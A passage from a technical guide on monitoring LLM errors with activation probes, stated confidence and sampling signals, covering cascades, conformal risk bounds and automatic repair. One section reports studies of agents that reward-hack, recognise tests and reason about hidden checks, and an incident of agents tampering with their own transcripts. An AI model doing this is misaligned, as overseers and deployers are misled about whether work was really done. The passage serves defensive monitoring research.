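Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete sentences about real people, places and works, and sorted the errors by cause. They blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they concluded that an association with the subject had produced the error. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. If the change was smaller, the model had apparently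 used little knowledge of the subject.

Probes were good at detecting errors that were not driven by an association, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93. On errors that were, they reached only 0.57 to 0.69, even when trained on errors of this kind. The AUROC for token probabilities was 0.86 to 0.89 on the first kind of error and just below chance on the second. The probes seem to have read activations just before the answer, and reading them after it might have helped a little.

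Associations caused about 15% of errors overall, but a much larger share of errors about famous subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, Llama 3 8B completed 52% of sentences correctly, made an association error in 14% and made another kind of error in 34%. Associations therefore caused nearly 30% of the errors about these subjects, compared with about 1% for the most obscure. Tests that use mainly obscure facts will overstate how well a monitor performs for users who ask about Apple or Toyota.

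### Errors in step-by-step reasoning

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes an error that a probe caught but the model's stated confidence missed. Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5 out of 5, while the probe gave the solution a 93% probability of being wrong. Yuan, Su and colleagues trained their probes on solutions to 100 competition maths problems and tested them on 200 others.

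For this model, the probe's AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples, 0.721 for P(True), 0.676 for token probabilities and 0.674 for stated confidence. Stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

That result is unusually good. On the same number of test problems (200), the probe's AUROC was 0.811 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.724 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Qwen2.5-7B figure has a margin of error of about ±0.07, but it is similar to Wang's results for computation errors, which rest on many more answers. A deployer should therefore expect an AUROC closer to 0.75 than to 0.95.

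The highest figures may also come partly from unfinished solutions. In at least some runs, the researchers limited each solution to 512 tokens. A solution cut off at that limit would have no final answer and would presumably count as wrong, and a probe reading its last token could easily detect the cutoff. This might explain why Qwen2.5-72B had the highest AUROC in cross-validation, 0.977, even though it solved only 33% of the training problems, compared with 62% for the 7B model.

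To control for difficulty, the researchers generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both, including 14 for a DeepSeek reasoning model. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong solutions had an average score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were closer, at 0.50 for wrong solutions and 0.45 for right ones. For the DeepSeek model, the researchers found no reliable difference, so its overall AUROC of 0.852 may come mostly from recognising hard problems.

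Yuan and colleagues' probe shows only that activations contain information that predicts errors. This does not establish their conclusion that models detect their own reasoning errors and conceal them. A simple word-count classifier predicted errors poorly from the text of the first step (0.59), but Kirin's comparison of text classifiers showed that a better classifier might have predicted them more accurately.

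### Wrong figures from earlier steps

Many systems have a model work through several steps, each building on the last. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tests what happens when an earlier step is wrong. The study generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced one intermediate answer with an incorrect value, for example by adding 1, multiplying by 10, or using the wrong unit. It then trained a probe to distinguish the altered problems from the originals.

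The probe detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups. When the researchers left one type of error out of training, the probe still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91. But among the altered problems, it could not predict which ones would end in a wrong answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Stated confidence did not predict this either, because the models mostly chose one of the two extremes of the scale and were wrong about equally often at both.

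Some of the near-perfect detection probably comes from the text itself. A probe that averaged the tokens' input vectors, before the first layer had processed them, reached about 0.91. At that stage the vectors only identify the tokens, so the probe cannot be checking the arithmetic. It may be detecting unusual numbers or units in the altered problems.

The paper concludes that probes are "a necessary complement" to stated confidence, but this does not follow from the experiment. To establish that a probe is necessary, the experiment would have to show that simpler checks fail. These include asking the model directly whether an earlier step is wrong, giving the text to a classifier, or redoing each calculation with a program. For arithmetic, the program would find every altered value. A probe that can't predict which final answers are wrong also doesn't complement stated confidence in the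 most obvious sense.

Still, the chance-level result is weaker evidence against probes than it appears. The researchers trained the probe to detect altered steps, and one trained on graded final answers might have done better. They also measured failure only among altered problems, whereas a deployer sees all of a model's answers together. Across all answers, the value of detecting a wrong step depends on how often such a step makes the final answer wrong. The altered steps made little difference in this experiment. The four standard set-ups solved only 23 to 31% of the original problems, and the altered values lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points. In the filings example, a wrong revenue figure would nearly always produce a wrong growth rate, so detecting the wrong figure would usually detect a wrong answer too.

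### False passages and wrong documents

A wrong figure can also come from the source text. In *FinVeriQA*, as described earlier, samples agreed slightly more often when the evidence was corrupted. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2025) found the same with token-level uncertainty. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to write plausible but misleading passages for 3,000 questions and gave these to three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When a misleading passage led a model to mostly get wrong a question it had mostly answered correctly without one, its measured uncertainty stayed low. For Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty was lower with the misleading passage than without a passage.

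Zhou and colleagues also trained probes, which detected wrong answers better than token probabilities or P(True) in most comparisons. For Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, the best probe scored 0.794 and the best other signal scored 0.642. But these tests apparently did not include the misleading passages, so they don't show that a probe would detect errors caused by a false source.

There is good reason to doubt that a probe would catch errors that come from the sources. The model's instructions, like those in most document-based systems, told it to answer only from the sources provided. A model that repeats a false passage is therefore doing its task correctly, and its activations may show no sign of a problem. If a search tool gives the filings model the accounts of a subsidiary with a similar name, the model may calculate the subsidiary's growth rate perfectly. A probe could perhaps learn to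 detect a conflict between the accounts and a figure from the model's training, but for most companies and years the model won't have such a figure.

The better remedy is to check the document. Before the model answers, the deployer can compare its company name, fiscal year and filing date with the request, then show those details next to the result.

### Agents that fake success

An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, can also fail by reward hacking, which is satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to make a set of accounts balance might alter one entry until the check passes. In a September 2026 study, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks.

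The definition covers copying a memorised solution instead of working one out, and Goodfire's examples also include a model recognising that it is in a test and reasoning about hidden checks. The figures therefore don't measure the share of runs in which an agent faked its result. Behaviour on public benchmarks may also differ from behaviour on a company's own work.

Goodfire looked for an internal signal of reward hacking by computing the difference between a model's average activations on simple synthetic code examples with and without it. It then searched internet text for the passages whose activations lay furthest along this direction. One passage described computers that manufacturers design to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another described an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. Neither resembles the code examples, which is good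 evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning.

Activations are more promising for detecting cheating than for detecting factual errors. A model can get a birth year wrong without its activations containing anything about an error, but to exploit a test it generally has to compute something about the test. Stated confidence could mislead even if it is accurate, because an agent that has altered the accounts can truthfully report 100% confidence that they balance. It is better to ask whether the agent altered anything, but one that has cheated may not answer honestly. In a July 2026 security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

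Besides such a probe, a deployer should keep checks that the agent cannot change, such as a second copy of the accounts.

### Outdated facts

If a company appointed a new chair after a model's training ended, the model will probably name the previous one. That answer was correct when the model learned it, so a signal based on doubt has little to detect. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each signal could separate facts that had changed since a model's training cutoff from facts that had not. It covered six models with up to 9 billion parameters, using questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Token probabilities, semantic entropy, and probes trained on correctness or uncertainty all had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56.

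A probe trained specifically to recognise changed facts, however, reached 0.80 to 0.93. The model can't contain the name of someone appointed after its training, but it can contain information about how likely a change was, such as how long the current chair has served. The researchers compared the probe with a formula that uses only how often a post changed hands before the cutoff:

s = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since the cutoff)

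Here ρ is the average number of changes per year. If a post changed hands once every four years, ρ is 0.25, and the estimated chance of a change within two years after the cutoff is 1 − e^−0.5, or 39%. On facts with at least one earlier change, this formula scored 0.709, better than every signal based on doubt. The probe scored 0.905 on the same facts.

In a simulation where a deployer could look up 20% of answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, the formula 49%, uncertainty about the first token 45%, and a correctness probe 29%. A deployer without access to activations could therefore get much of the benefit from the formula, or look up any fact likely to change.

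One probe's failure to find information in a model's activations doesn't show that the information is absent. Correctness probes failed in this experiment, but a probe trained with the right labels might still detect these errors. Training one requires someone to anticipate the type of error and collect examples of it, and the study covers only a few kinds of facts with well-documented dates.

Falsehoods that appeared throughout the training text are harder to detect. The model learned them the same way it learned true facts, and they involve no change over time for a probe to predict. Cheang and colleagues' results on associations suggest that even a dedicated probe would struggle. A second model may repeat the error if it learned from the same websites, so the reliable check is to compare the claim with a trusted reference.

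### Misunderstood requests and where stated confidence works better

An analyst who asks for growth "in the latest year" may mean the last fiscal year or the last twelve months. If the model picks the wrong period but calculates correctly, its activations may look the same as when it answers correctly. A probe trained on enough graded answers to such questions could learn that they are risky, but it couldn't identify the misunderstanding.

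A deployer can ask the model to state its confidence along with how it interpreted the request, what it assumed, and what would change its answer. If the model replies "75%, because the filing gives both an original and a restated figure for 2024," the reviewer knows which line to check, whereas with only a probe's score of 0.75 they would have to search the whole answer. This advantage of stated confidence matters most when answers are long and reviewers have little time.

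The reason a model gives for its confidence rating may not be what produced the rating. The Gemma experiments suggest that a model can retrieve a stored assessment when asked for its confidence, and it could then produce a plausible reason. This is often acceptable for the reviewer, who can still check whether the filing contains a restated figure. But the reviewer should not treat the absence of a stated doubt as evidence that the answer is right.

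Stated confidence is also the better choice when a deployer has no graded answers for a task. Wang trained a probe on one financial benchmark and applied it to the other. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually below that of the output-side signals on the new benchmark. On some tasks stated confidence ranks answers better, as it did for simple sums in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests.

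The table compares the signals for each kind of error. "Asking" covers both stated confidence and P(True). Where no experiment has tested a signal, the entry is a judgement based on how the error arises.

| Kind of error | Asking the model | Token probabilities and sampling agreement | Probe | Another useful check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer varies between samples | Fair to good | Good, especially sampling | Good | A second model |
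| Same wrong answer in every sample | Weak to fair | Near chance | Fair to good | A different, stronger model |
| Wrong calculation from a filing, repeated in every sample | Weak | Near chance | Fair | Recalculation by a program |
| Popular misconception | Weak | Weak | Good on supplied answers, uncertain on the model's own | Trusted reference |
| False association with a famous subject | Untested | Near chance | Weak | Trusted reference |
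| Faulty step-by-step reasoning | Weak in the one model tested | Fair to good with sampling | Fair, occasionally very good | Solving the problem again with another model |
| Wrong figure from an earlier step | Weak | Weak | Detects the figure, but not whether the answer fails | Rechecking each step |
| False passage or wrong document | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Checking the source, company and date |
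| Agent fakes success | Unreliable | Unlikely to help | Promising with its own training data | Tests the agent cannot alter |
| Outdated fact | Untested | Near chance | Good only if trained on changed facts | Current source |
| False fact learned in training | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Trusted reference |
| Misunderstood request | Useful if the model states its interpretation | Helps if samples interpret it differently | Unlikely to identify the misunderstanding | Asking the user |

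## Combining the signals and acting on an alarm

A deployer that has both stated confidence and a probe needs a rule for combining the two scores into one decision about each answer. It can flag an answer when either score suggests an error, merge the scores into one, or compute the score that takes more compute only when the other is inconclusive.

### Flagging an answer if either signal fires

Suppose each of two monitors catches 40% of the filings model's 200 errors and raises a false alarm on 8% of its 800 right answers, so each flags 144 answers. If they miss errors independently, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and catch 64%. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where each a is the share of errors one detector catches. It holds only if any dependence between the detectors is weak.

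False alarms rise by the same arithmetic, from 8% to 15.4% of right answers. Together, the two signals flag 251 answers instead of 144. If reviewers can still read only 144, the deployer has to tighten both thresholds, which removes much of the gain.

This rule suits signals that detect different faults. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses one score for whether a question can be answered and another for whether the answer is correct, and returns an answer only if both scores pass. A threshold on answerability alone could not bring the upper bound on wrong answers below 31% for any model tested. The rule also suits simple programmed checks, such as the earlier check of a growth rate's sign, which should raise a flag whatever the probe's score.

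### Merging the scores with a regression

The deployer can instead fit a logistic regression that takes both scores and returns one probability that the answer is wrong:

p = σ(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)

Here s₁ is the log-odds of an error according to recalibrated stated confidence, s₂ is the log-odds according to the probe, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. (The log-odds of a probability q are log(q/(1 − q)).)

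If both scores are well calibrated and are independent of each other among right answers and among wrong ones, both weights are 1 by Bayes' rule. For a model that is wrong 20% of the time, b is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This constant corrects for counting the base rate twice, since each score already includes it. Suppose an answer has a 12% chance of being wrong according to its stated confidence and 70% according to the probe. The log-odds are −1.99 and 0.85, the total with the constant is 0.25, and the combined probability is 56%. Real signals share some information, so the fitted weights will usually be lower.

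How much a second score adds depends on its quality and on how far it repeats the other. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, and d is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a d of 0.82, and 0.58 to a d of 0.29. For the best weighted sum of two such scores,

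d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂)/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores within each group. Adding an independent signal with an AUROC of 0.58 to a probe with 0.72 gives only 0.73. If the two have a correlation of 0.3, the gain vanishes. Two independent signals at 0.72 would reach 0.80.

Ghosh and colleagues found that raw stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with sampling agreement and probe scores. This low correlation makes stated confidence useful in a combination only if it also predicts errors, since a random number would be uncorrelated with both signals too. That is doubtful here because the models gave nearly every answer a rating of 90 or more.

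Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, fitted this kind of regression to semantic entropy and a probe that reads only the question. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that the combination generally helps. Averaged over the models, however, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC from 0.826 to 0.839 on trivia but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.744 on biomedical questions and from 0.702 to 0.691 on medical exam questions.

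A good combination should rarely do worse than its better input, because the regression can give a useless score a weight near zero. But for Ministral 8B on the medical questions, semantic entropy scored 0.772 alone, the probe 0.569, and the two together 0.628. This is likely because Phillips and colleagues trained the regression on the same answers as the probe, a flaw they acknowledge. A probe performs better on its training answers than on new ones, so the regression probably gave it too much weight.

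Wang avoided this by scoring each training answer with a probe that had not been trained on it. On questions about company filings, combining the probe with token probabilities and P(True) raised AUROC over the probe alone by 0.008 for Qwen3-8B, 0.028 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.020 for Gemma 2 9B. On the smaller benchmark of financial tables, the combination raised AUROC for Qwen and Llama but lowered it by 0.019 for Gemma.

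A regression is the natural choice when reviewers work down a single list and the deployer has a few hundred graded answers with both scores. It fits only three numbers, so it needs far less data than the probe. Phillips and colleagues tried a small neural network instead and found no consistent advantage.

### Running the cheap signal first

A cascade runs a cheap check on every answer and a costlier one on those the cheap check does not settle. If check i costs cᵢ and passes on a share βᵢ of the answers it sees, the average cost per answer is

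c₁ + β₁c₂ + β₁β₂c₃ + …

In *The Alignment Tax*, the first check settled 57% of queries, and the whole cascade cost about 72% as much as running every check on every query. The saving grows with the difference in cost between checks. If a probe is nearly free and a second model costs 2 cents per answer, using the second model on only 300 of 1,000 answers costs $6 instead of $20. Running a probe and token probabilities in sequence saves almost nothing, since both are nearly free.

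The answers to pass to a larger model are those that score near the low-compute check's threshold, where that check is least reliable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes using a larger model to judge every answer that scores between t − δ and t + δ, where t is the threshold. Widening this band beyond a certain point increased both the error rate and the amount of computation, although the margins of error overlapped.

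*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar limit. Its cascade ran the strongest of several small models first and consulted the others only when that model was uncertain. On three of five types of hallucination, the cascade beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol by 0.6 to 2.6 points of balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on right items and accuracy on wrong items) at 1 to 3% of the cost. On the other two types, it trailed by 3.9 and 7.1 points. It did best when the first model referred 20 to 30% of the items to the others, but the best settings differed by type, so a deployer would have to tune them on its own model's answers.

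A cascade fails if its first signal is uninformative. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models graded students' work and passed doubtful decisions to larger ones, which cut costs by 49 to 81%. The GPT and Claude cascades' agreement with the reference grades was statistically indistinguishable from the large model's alone, but the Gemini cascade lost quality because its small model's confidence was poorly calibrated.

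The small-model stage of a cascade can also take more computation than it seems. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a cascade based on sampling agreement generates several small-model answers to every question. On a synthetic benchmark, a baseline that needed no extra computation matched semantic entropy exactly, while on school maths problems semantic entropy did far better than the baseline. The two cases would have looked the same without that comparison.

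Wang tested a way of dividing reviewers' time between two signals. Reviewers first read the answers whose output looked most doubtful, then spent the rest of their time on those the probe ranked highest. When they read 20% of answers, this method caught 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more errors than the probe alone, a difference that could be due to chance. For Llama, the method gave 80% of the reading to answers chosen by their output and caught only 16% of confident errors, compared with 26% for the probe.

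### How many errors the reviewers will find

Suppose the filings model has stated high confidence in 1,000 answers, 200 of them are wrong, and reviewers can read 100. Under the normal assumption, right answers have suspicion scores with an average of 0 and wrong answers have an average of d. The threshold t that flags 100 answers solves

800 × [1 − Φ(t)] + 200 × [1 − Φ(t − d)] = 100

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, 200 are wrong, and a monitor flags the 100 with the highest scores. For an AUROC of 0.72, d is 0.82 and the threshold t is 1.52. About 6.4% of right answers and 24.3% of wrong ones score above t, so the monitor flags 51 right answers and 49 wrong ones. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.58 flags 29 wrong answers, and a random choice of 100 answers would include about 20. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.72 finds 6 of them among its 100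 flagged answers.

Wang's results suggest that the assumption is reasonable. Among Qwen3-8B's confident answers, 23% were wrong, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.766. From these figures, the calculation predicts that 45% of the most suspect 30% of answers are wrong, which matches the measured rate. For the most suspect 5%, it predicts 70%, compared with a measured 79%.

To decide whether the reviews are worthwhile, the deployer has to price them. Suppose a missed error costs 300 dollars on average, a review costs 20 dollars, and reviewers recognise every error they read. The total cost in dollars is then 300 times the number of missed errors plus 20 times the number of reviews.

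| How the 100 answers are chosen | Errors found, 200 wrong | Total cost | Errors found, 20 wrong | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | $60,000 | 0 | $6,000 |
| At random | 20 | $56,000 | 2 | $7,400 |
| Monitor with AUROC 0.58 | 29 | $53,300 | 3 | $7,100 |
| Monitor with AUROC 0.72 | 49 | $47,300 | 6 | $6,200 |

With 200 errors, the better monitor saves 6,000 dollars per 1,000 answers compared with the weaker one, so that is the most the deployer should pay for the improvement. With 20 errors, the difference falls to 900 dollars, and even with the better monitor, reading 100 answers costs more than the losses it prevents.

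A review costs 20 dollars and a missed error costs 300, so reviewing an answer saves money on average when its chance of being wrong exceeds 6.7%, or 8.3% if reviewers notice only 80% of the errors they read. With 200 errors, the next answer below the cut-off still has a 38% chance of being wrong. Reviewing it would save about 95 dollars on average after the cost of the review, so the deployer should pay for more reviewers. With 20 errors, the deployer should stop after about 29 answers, which would save roughly 230 dollars compared with no review.

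### Bounding the error rate among accepted answers

A review budget limits how many answers are checked, but not how many errors get through. A deployer that wants to promise that at most 5% of its released answers are wrong might choose the loosest threshold that meets this target on a set of graded answers. Phillips and colleagues did this with about 150 answers per model and targets from 5 to 30%. On trivia, the error rate on new answers differed from the target by an average of 6 percentage points with the probe and 8 with semantic entropy.

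Conformal methods allow for chance when choosing the threshold. They don't require the scores to be calibrated or to follow any particular distribution, but they do assume that graded and new answers are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. This assumption fails if users start asking harder questions.

Conformal risk control, a common version, limits the share of all questions that receive an accepted wrong answer. If a threshold accepts k wrong answers among n graded ones, it is allowed when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example with 300 graded answers and a target of 6.5%. At most 18 wrong answers may be accepted, since 19/301 is 6.31%. The limit holds on average over possible calibration samples and new questions (*Pause and Reflect*, 2026), so the share in a particular month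 can exceed it.

The error rate among answers released to users can exceed the 5% target, because the target is a share of all graded answers, including those the system doesn't accept. With 500 graded answers, the filings deployer could accept 24 wrong ones and still meet the target. If it accepted 250 answers in all, 9.6% of those would be wrong.

The error rate among accepted answers is harder to control because, as the threshold loosens, each extra right answer lowers it and each extra wrong one raises it. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), the COIN method handles this with upper confidence bounds, while the newer LEC method is less conservative. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an exact example in which LEC's threshold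 rule exceeds its target. Their correction starts from a threshold that separate data show to be safe and loosens it only slightly, so it sometimes accepts few answers.

The simplest sound procedure is to fix the threshold on one set of graded answers and test it on another, as *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* does. Suppose the threshold accepts 300 answers in the new set and 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper limit for a proportion, is about 6.4% at 95% confidence, so the deployer can promise an error rate below 7% but not below 5%.

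Guaranteeing a low error rate requires many graded answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* calculates that certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, while choosing among ten thresholds, takes at least 44 accepted answers, even if all of them are right. Each threshold gets a tenth of the allowed 10% chance of failure, or 1%, and a system with a 10% error rate would get 44 answers in a row right just under 1% of the time (0.9⁴⁴). Certifying an error rate of at most 1% for a single threshold, with the same confidence, would take 230 accepted answers without an error.

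No method can make up for a poor score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that if a model is wrong at rate μ and the target is α, any system that meets the target must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers. To go from 20% wrong to 5%, the filings deployer must withhold at least 15.8%, even with a perfect ranking. With a monitor whose AUROC is 0.72, it would have to withhold 87% under the normal assumption. Going from 20% to 15% would take about 19%. For most deployers, a monitor of this quality can lower the error rate somewhat but can't make an unreliable model reliable.

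Kotte also shows that merged scores keep the guarantee if the deployer fits the merging formula on separate data. In experiments with output-side scores, merging improved the ranking slightly, but Kotte could not certify any more cases. When Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to a second dataset where the model's error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 transfers broke the limit.

### Choosing a response

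Once a monitor flags an answer, the deployer has several options. The table draws on the previous section's evidence about kinds of error and on the repair experiments below.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold the answer | A wrong answer does far more harm than none | Users lose the right answers among those flagged |
| Send it to a person | Errors are expensive and the reviewer can check the source | Time and wages |
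| Retrieve a source | The model answered from memory, or the fact may have changed | No help if the model misreads a document it already has |
| Retry | Errors vary between attempts | Repeats stable errors and can spoil right answers |
| Use a stronger model | It is more accurate on the flagged questions themselves | Price, and errors the two models share |

Withholding an answer requires a higher probability of error than reviewing it does, because withholding also blocks correct answers. The risk level in EURO, the measure that Subramani and colleagues proposed, gives the threshold. If withholding a wrong answer saves 300 dollars and withholding a right one loses 100, the deployer should withhold when the probability of error exceeds 100/(100 + 300), or 25%. Withholding all 100 flagged answers gains 9,600 dollars if 49 are wrong but loses 7,600 dollars if only 6 are wrong.

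Replacing flagged answers with a stronger model's answers helps only if the stronger model is more accurate than the first on those questions. If 49 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, a stronger model that gets 75 right adds 24 correct answers, but if only 6 are wrong, it loses 19. The deployer can reduce this risk by having the stronger model answer independently and sending the case to a person only if the two models disagree.

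Keeping some of the first model's answers can be more accurate than using the stronger model throughout. In *SafeGround* (2026), a small model located items on a computer screen and passed uncertain cases to Gemini 3 Pro. The pair was right 58.7% of the time, an improvement of 5.4% over Gemini alone. This was presumably because the two models had different strengths.

### Attempts at automatic repair

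Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using a probe to correct a model's answers to maths problems without involving anyone else, with little success.

They first steered each model by subtracting the probe's error direction from its activations as it generated text. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from 53% to 47% for Qwen2.5-3B and rose from 60% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. No setting raised both models' accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

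Next, they generated several solutions to each problem and kept the one the probe scored as least likely to be wrong. With 12 solutions per problem, the chosen solution was correct 62% of the time for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B model. Picking at random gave 56% and 72%, and taking the most common answer gave 75% for both. At least one of the 12 solutions was correct for 88% and 91% of the problems, so most of the failures came from the probe's choices. The 3B model's probe had detected errors extremely well across different problems, but it chose poorly among solutions to the same problem, which suggests that it had mostly learned which problems were hard.

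Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to review and correct their solutions. Doing this for every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points. Doing it only for solutions known to be wrong raised accuracy by 1 point, from 60% to 61% in one case and from 70% to 71% in another. So even with a perfect alarm, a retry would have fixed only about one error in 30 or 40.

Finally, they copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. Blending the old and new activations equally reduced accuracy from 65% to 0% for the 3B model and from 33% to 7% for the 7B model. Subtracting the error direction did raise the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% in this test, but those percentages would fit a set of only 15 problems, in which case the model would have solved two more.

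Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal, and that the probe can detect errors but not correct them. Their conclusion about the probe's practical use is sound, but the causal claim is less certain because replacing whole activation vectors can disrupt a model's computation whether or not the error signal plays a role in it.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested repairs on arithmetic problems with a wrong value planted in an earlier step. When the probe raised an alarm, the software could add a warning to recheck, regenerate the earlier step, or sample four versions of the next step and keep the one the probe scored lowest. The figures are for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems.

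| Repair | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerating the earlier step | 21 | 16 |
| Sampling four versions | 4 | 1 |

Regenerating the step made right answers wrong nearly as often as it corrected wrong ones. It worked best when the planted value had the wrong unit (7 corrected, 1 made wrong) and did more harm than good when the value used the wrong percentage (2 corrected, 4 made wrong), though these groups are tiny. Sampling was safer, correcting four answers and making none wrong on Llama 3.1 8B, but generation took about ten times as much compute. Every problem in the table contained a planted error, whereas in live use the software would also regenerate correct steps after false alarms, which could make more right answers wrong.

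If retrying flagged answers corrects 30% of the wrong ones and makes 10% of the right ones wrong, it increases the number of right answers only if more than 10/(30 + 10), or 25%, of the flagged answers are wrong. When 49 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, retrying them all gives a net gain of about 10 right answers, but when only 6 are wrong, it gives a net loss of about 8.

### Predicting which errors a model can correct

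Retrying can correct some errors on factual questions. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B check each of its trivia answers and then answer again, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. If deployers could tell in advance which errors the model would correct, they could have it retry those and send the rest to a person.

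The researchers trained a probe to predict which new answers would be right and tested it on the 856 wrong answers that the model had changed. The probe had an AUROC of 0.614, while a combination of stated confidence, token probabilities and the strength of the model's verdict scored 0.475, no better than chance. The result held after the researchers controlled for an estimate of whether the model knew the answer. The activations apparently contain some information about whether the model can find the right answer.

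An AUROC of 0.614 is still low. Under the normal assumption, if a third of the changed answers are right, the higher-scoring half would be right about 40% of the time and the other half about 26%, so most retries would fail in both groups. The probe did better in other tests, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 when the model replaced wrong answers supplied by the researchers, and 0.86 on a task with only three possible labels. Neither test is close to deployment, where the model has to correct its own open-ended answers.

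### What an alarm justifies

In the example with 200 errors, an alarm from the better monitor raises the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% to 49%. With 20 errors, the chance rises from 2% to 6%. Neither figure is high enough for the deployer to tell a user that the answer is wrong, but both can justify a check that takes little enough effort. The deployer should start with checks that bring in new evidence, such as recalculating the growth rate from the filing, and save reviewers' time for answers that a program can't settle.

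Software should replace an answer automatically only after a test on flagged answers that have been graded shows that replacement corrects clearly more errors than it introduces. Until then, the deployer should keep the original answer and show the reviewer both the original and the replacement.

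## Keeping the monitor valid after launch

A probe's weights stay the same after launch, but the questions, the prompt and the model can change. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it receives in use. After a shift, the scores may no longer rank wrong answers above right ones, in which case the deployer needs a new probe. Sometimes the scores only move up or down together, which leaves the ranking intact but puts the threshold in the wrong place. In the earlier example, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.72 flagged 100 of 1,000 answers. If every score rose by 0.3 standard deviations, it would flag 158 with the same AUROC.

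The software reports no fault in either case, so the deployer has to look for one.

| Change | How the failure shows | Test that reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New topics or question types | More missed errors, often with normal-looking scores | AUROC on graded answers of the new type |
| Longer inputs | The flag rate rises or falls with length | The same graded questions inside longer documents |
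| New prompt | Scores jump on the day of the change | Saved questions under the old and new prompts |
| New persona | False claims that suit the role get low suspicion scores | False claims the role would accept, against false claims it would reject |
| Fine-tuning | Scores drift, and new kinds of error go unflagged | Replay of saved answers, then grading of new ones |
| Quantisation | The flag rate moves, usually with a similar ranking | Replay of saved answers through both versions |
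| New model version | AUROC near 0.5, or scores bunched at one end | Grading of new answers, and a comparison with a retrained probe |
| Silent update by a provider | Different stated confidence on the same questions | A fixed set of questions, run every week |

### New topics and formats

A probe learns the features that distinguish errors in its training questions, and these may not distinguish errors in other questions. For example, Cho and colleagues' probes performed close to chance on other question sets when trained only on misconceptions. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested which probe inputs work best when the questions change. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of input, using seven question sets in three formats: short factual answers, yes–no questions and multiple choice.

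The table gives AUROCs for four of these inputs. The lookback ratio measures how much attention goes from the answer's tokens to the question, compared with the answer so far. Internal variance summarizes a whole answer in three numbers. Two measure how much the activations differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the token probabilities. The first column averages results over five models, and the other two columns are for Qwen3-8B alone.

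| Input to the probe | Same question set | New set, same format | New format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activations, last token and layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
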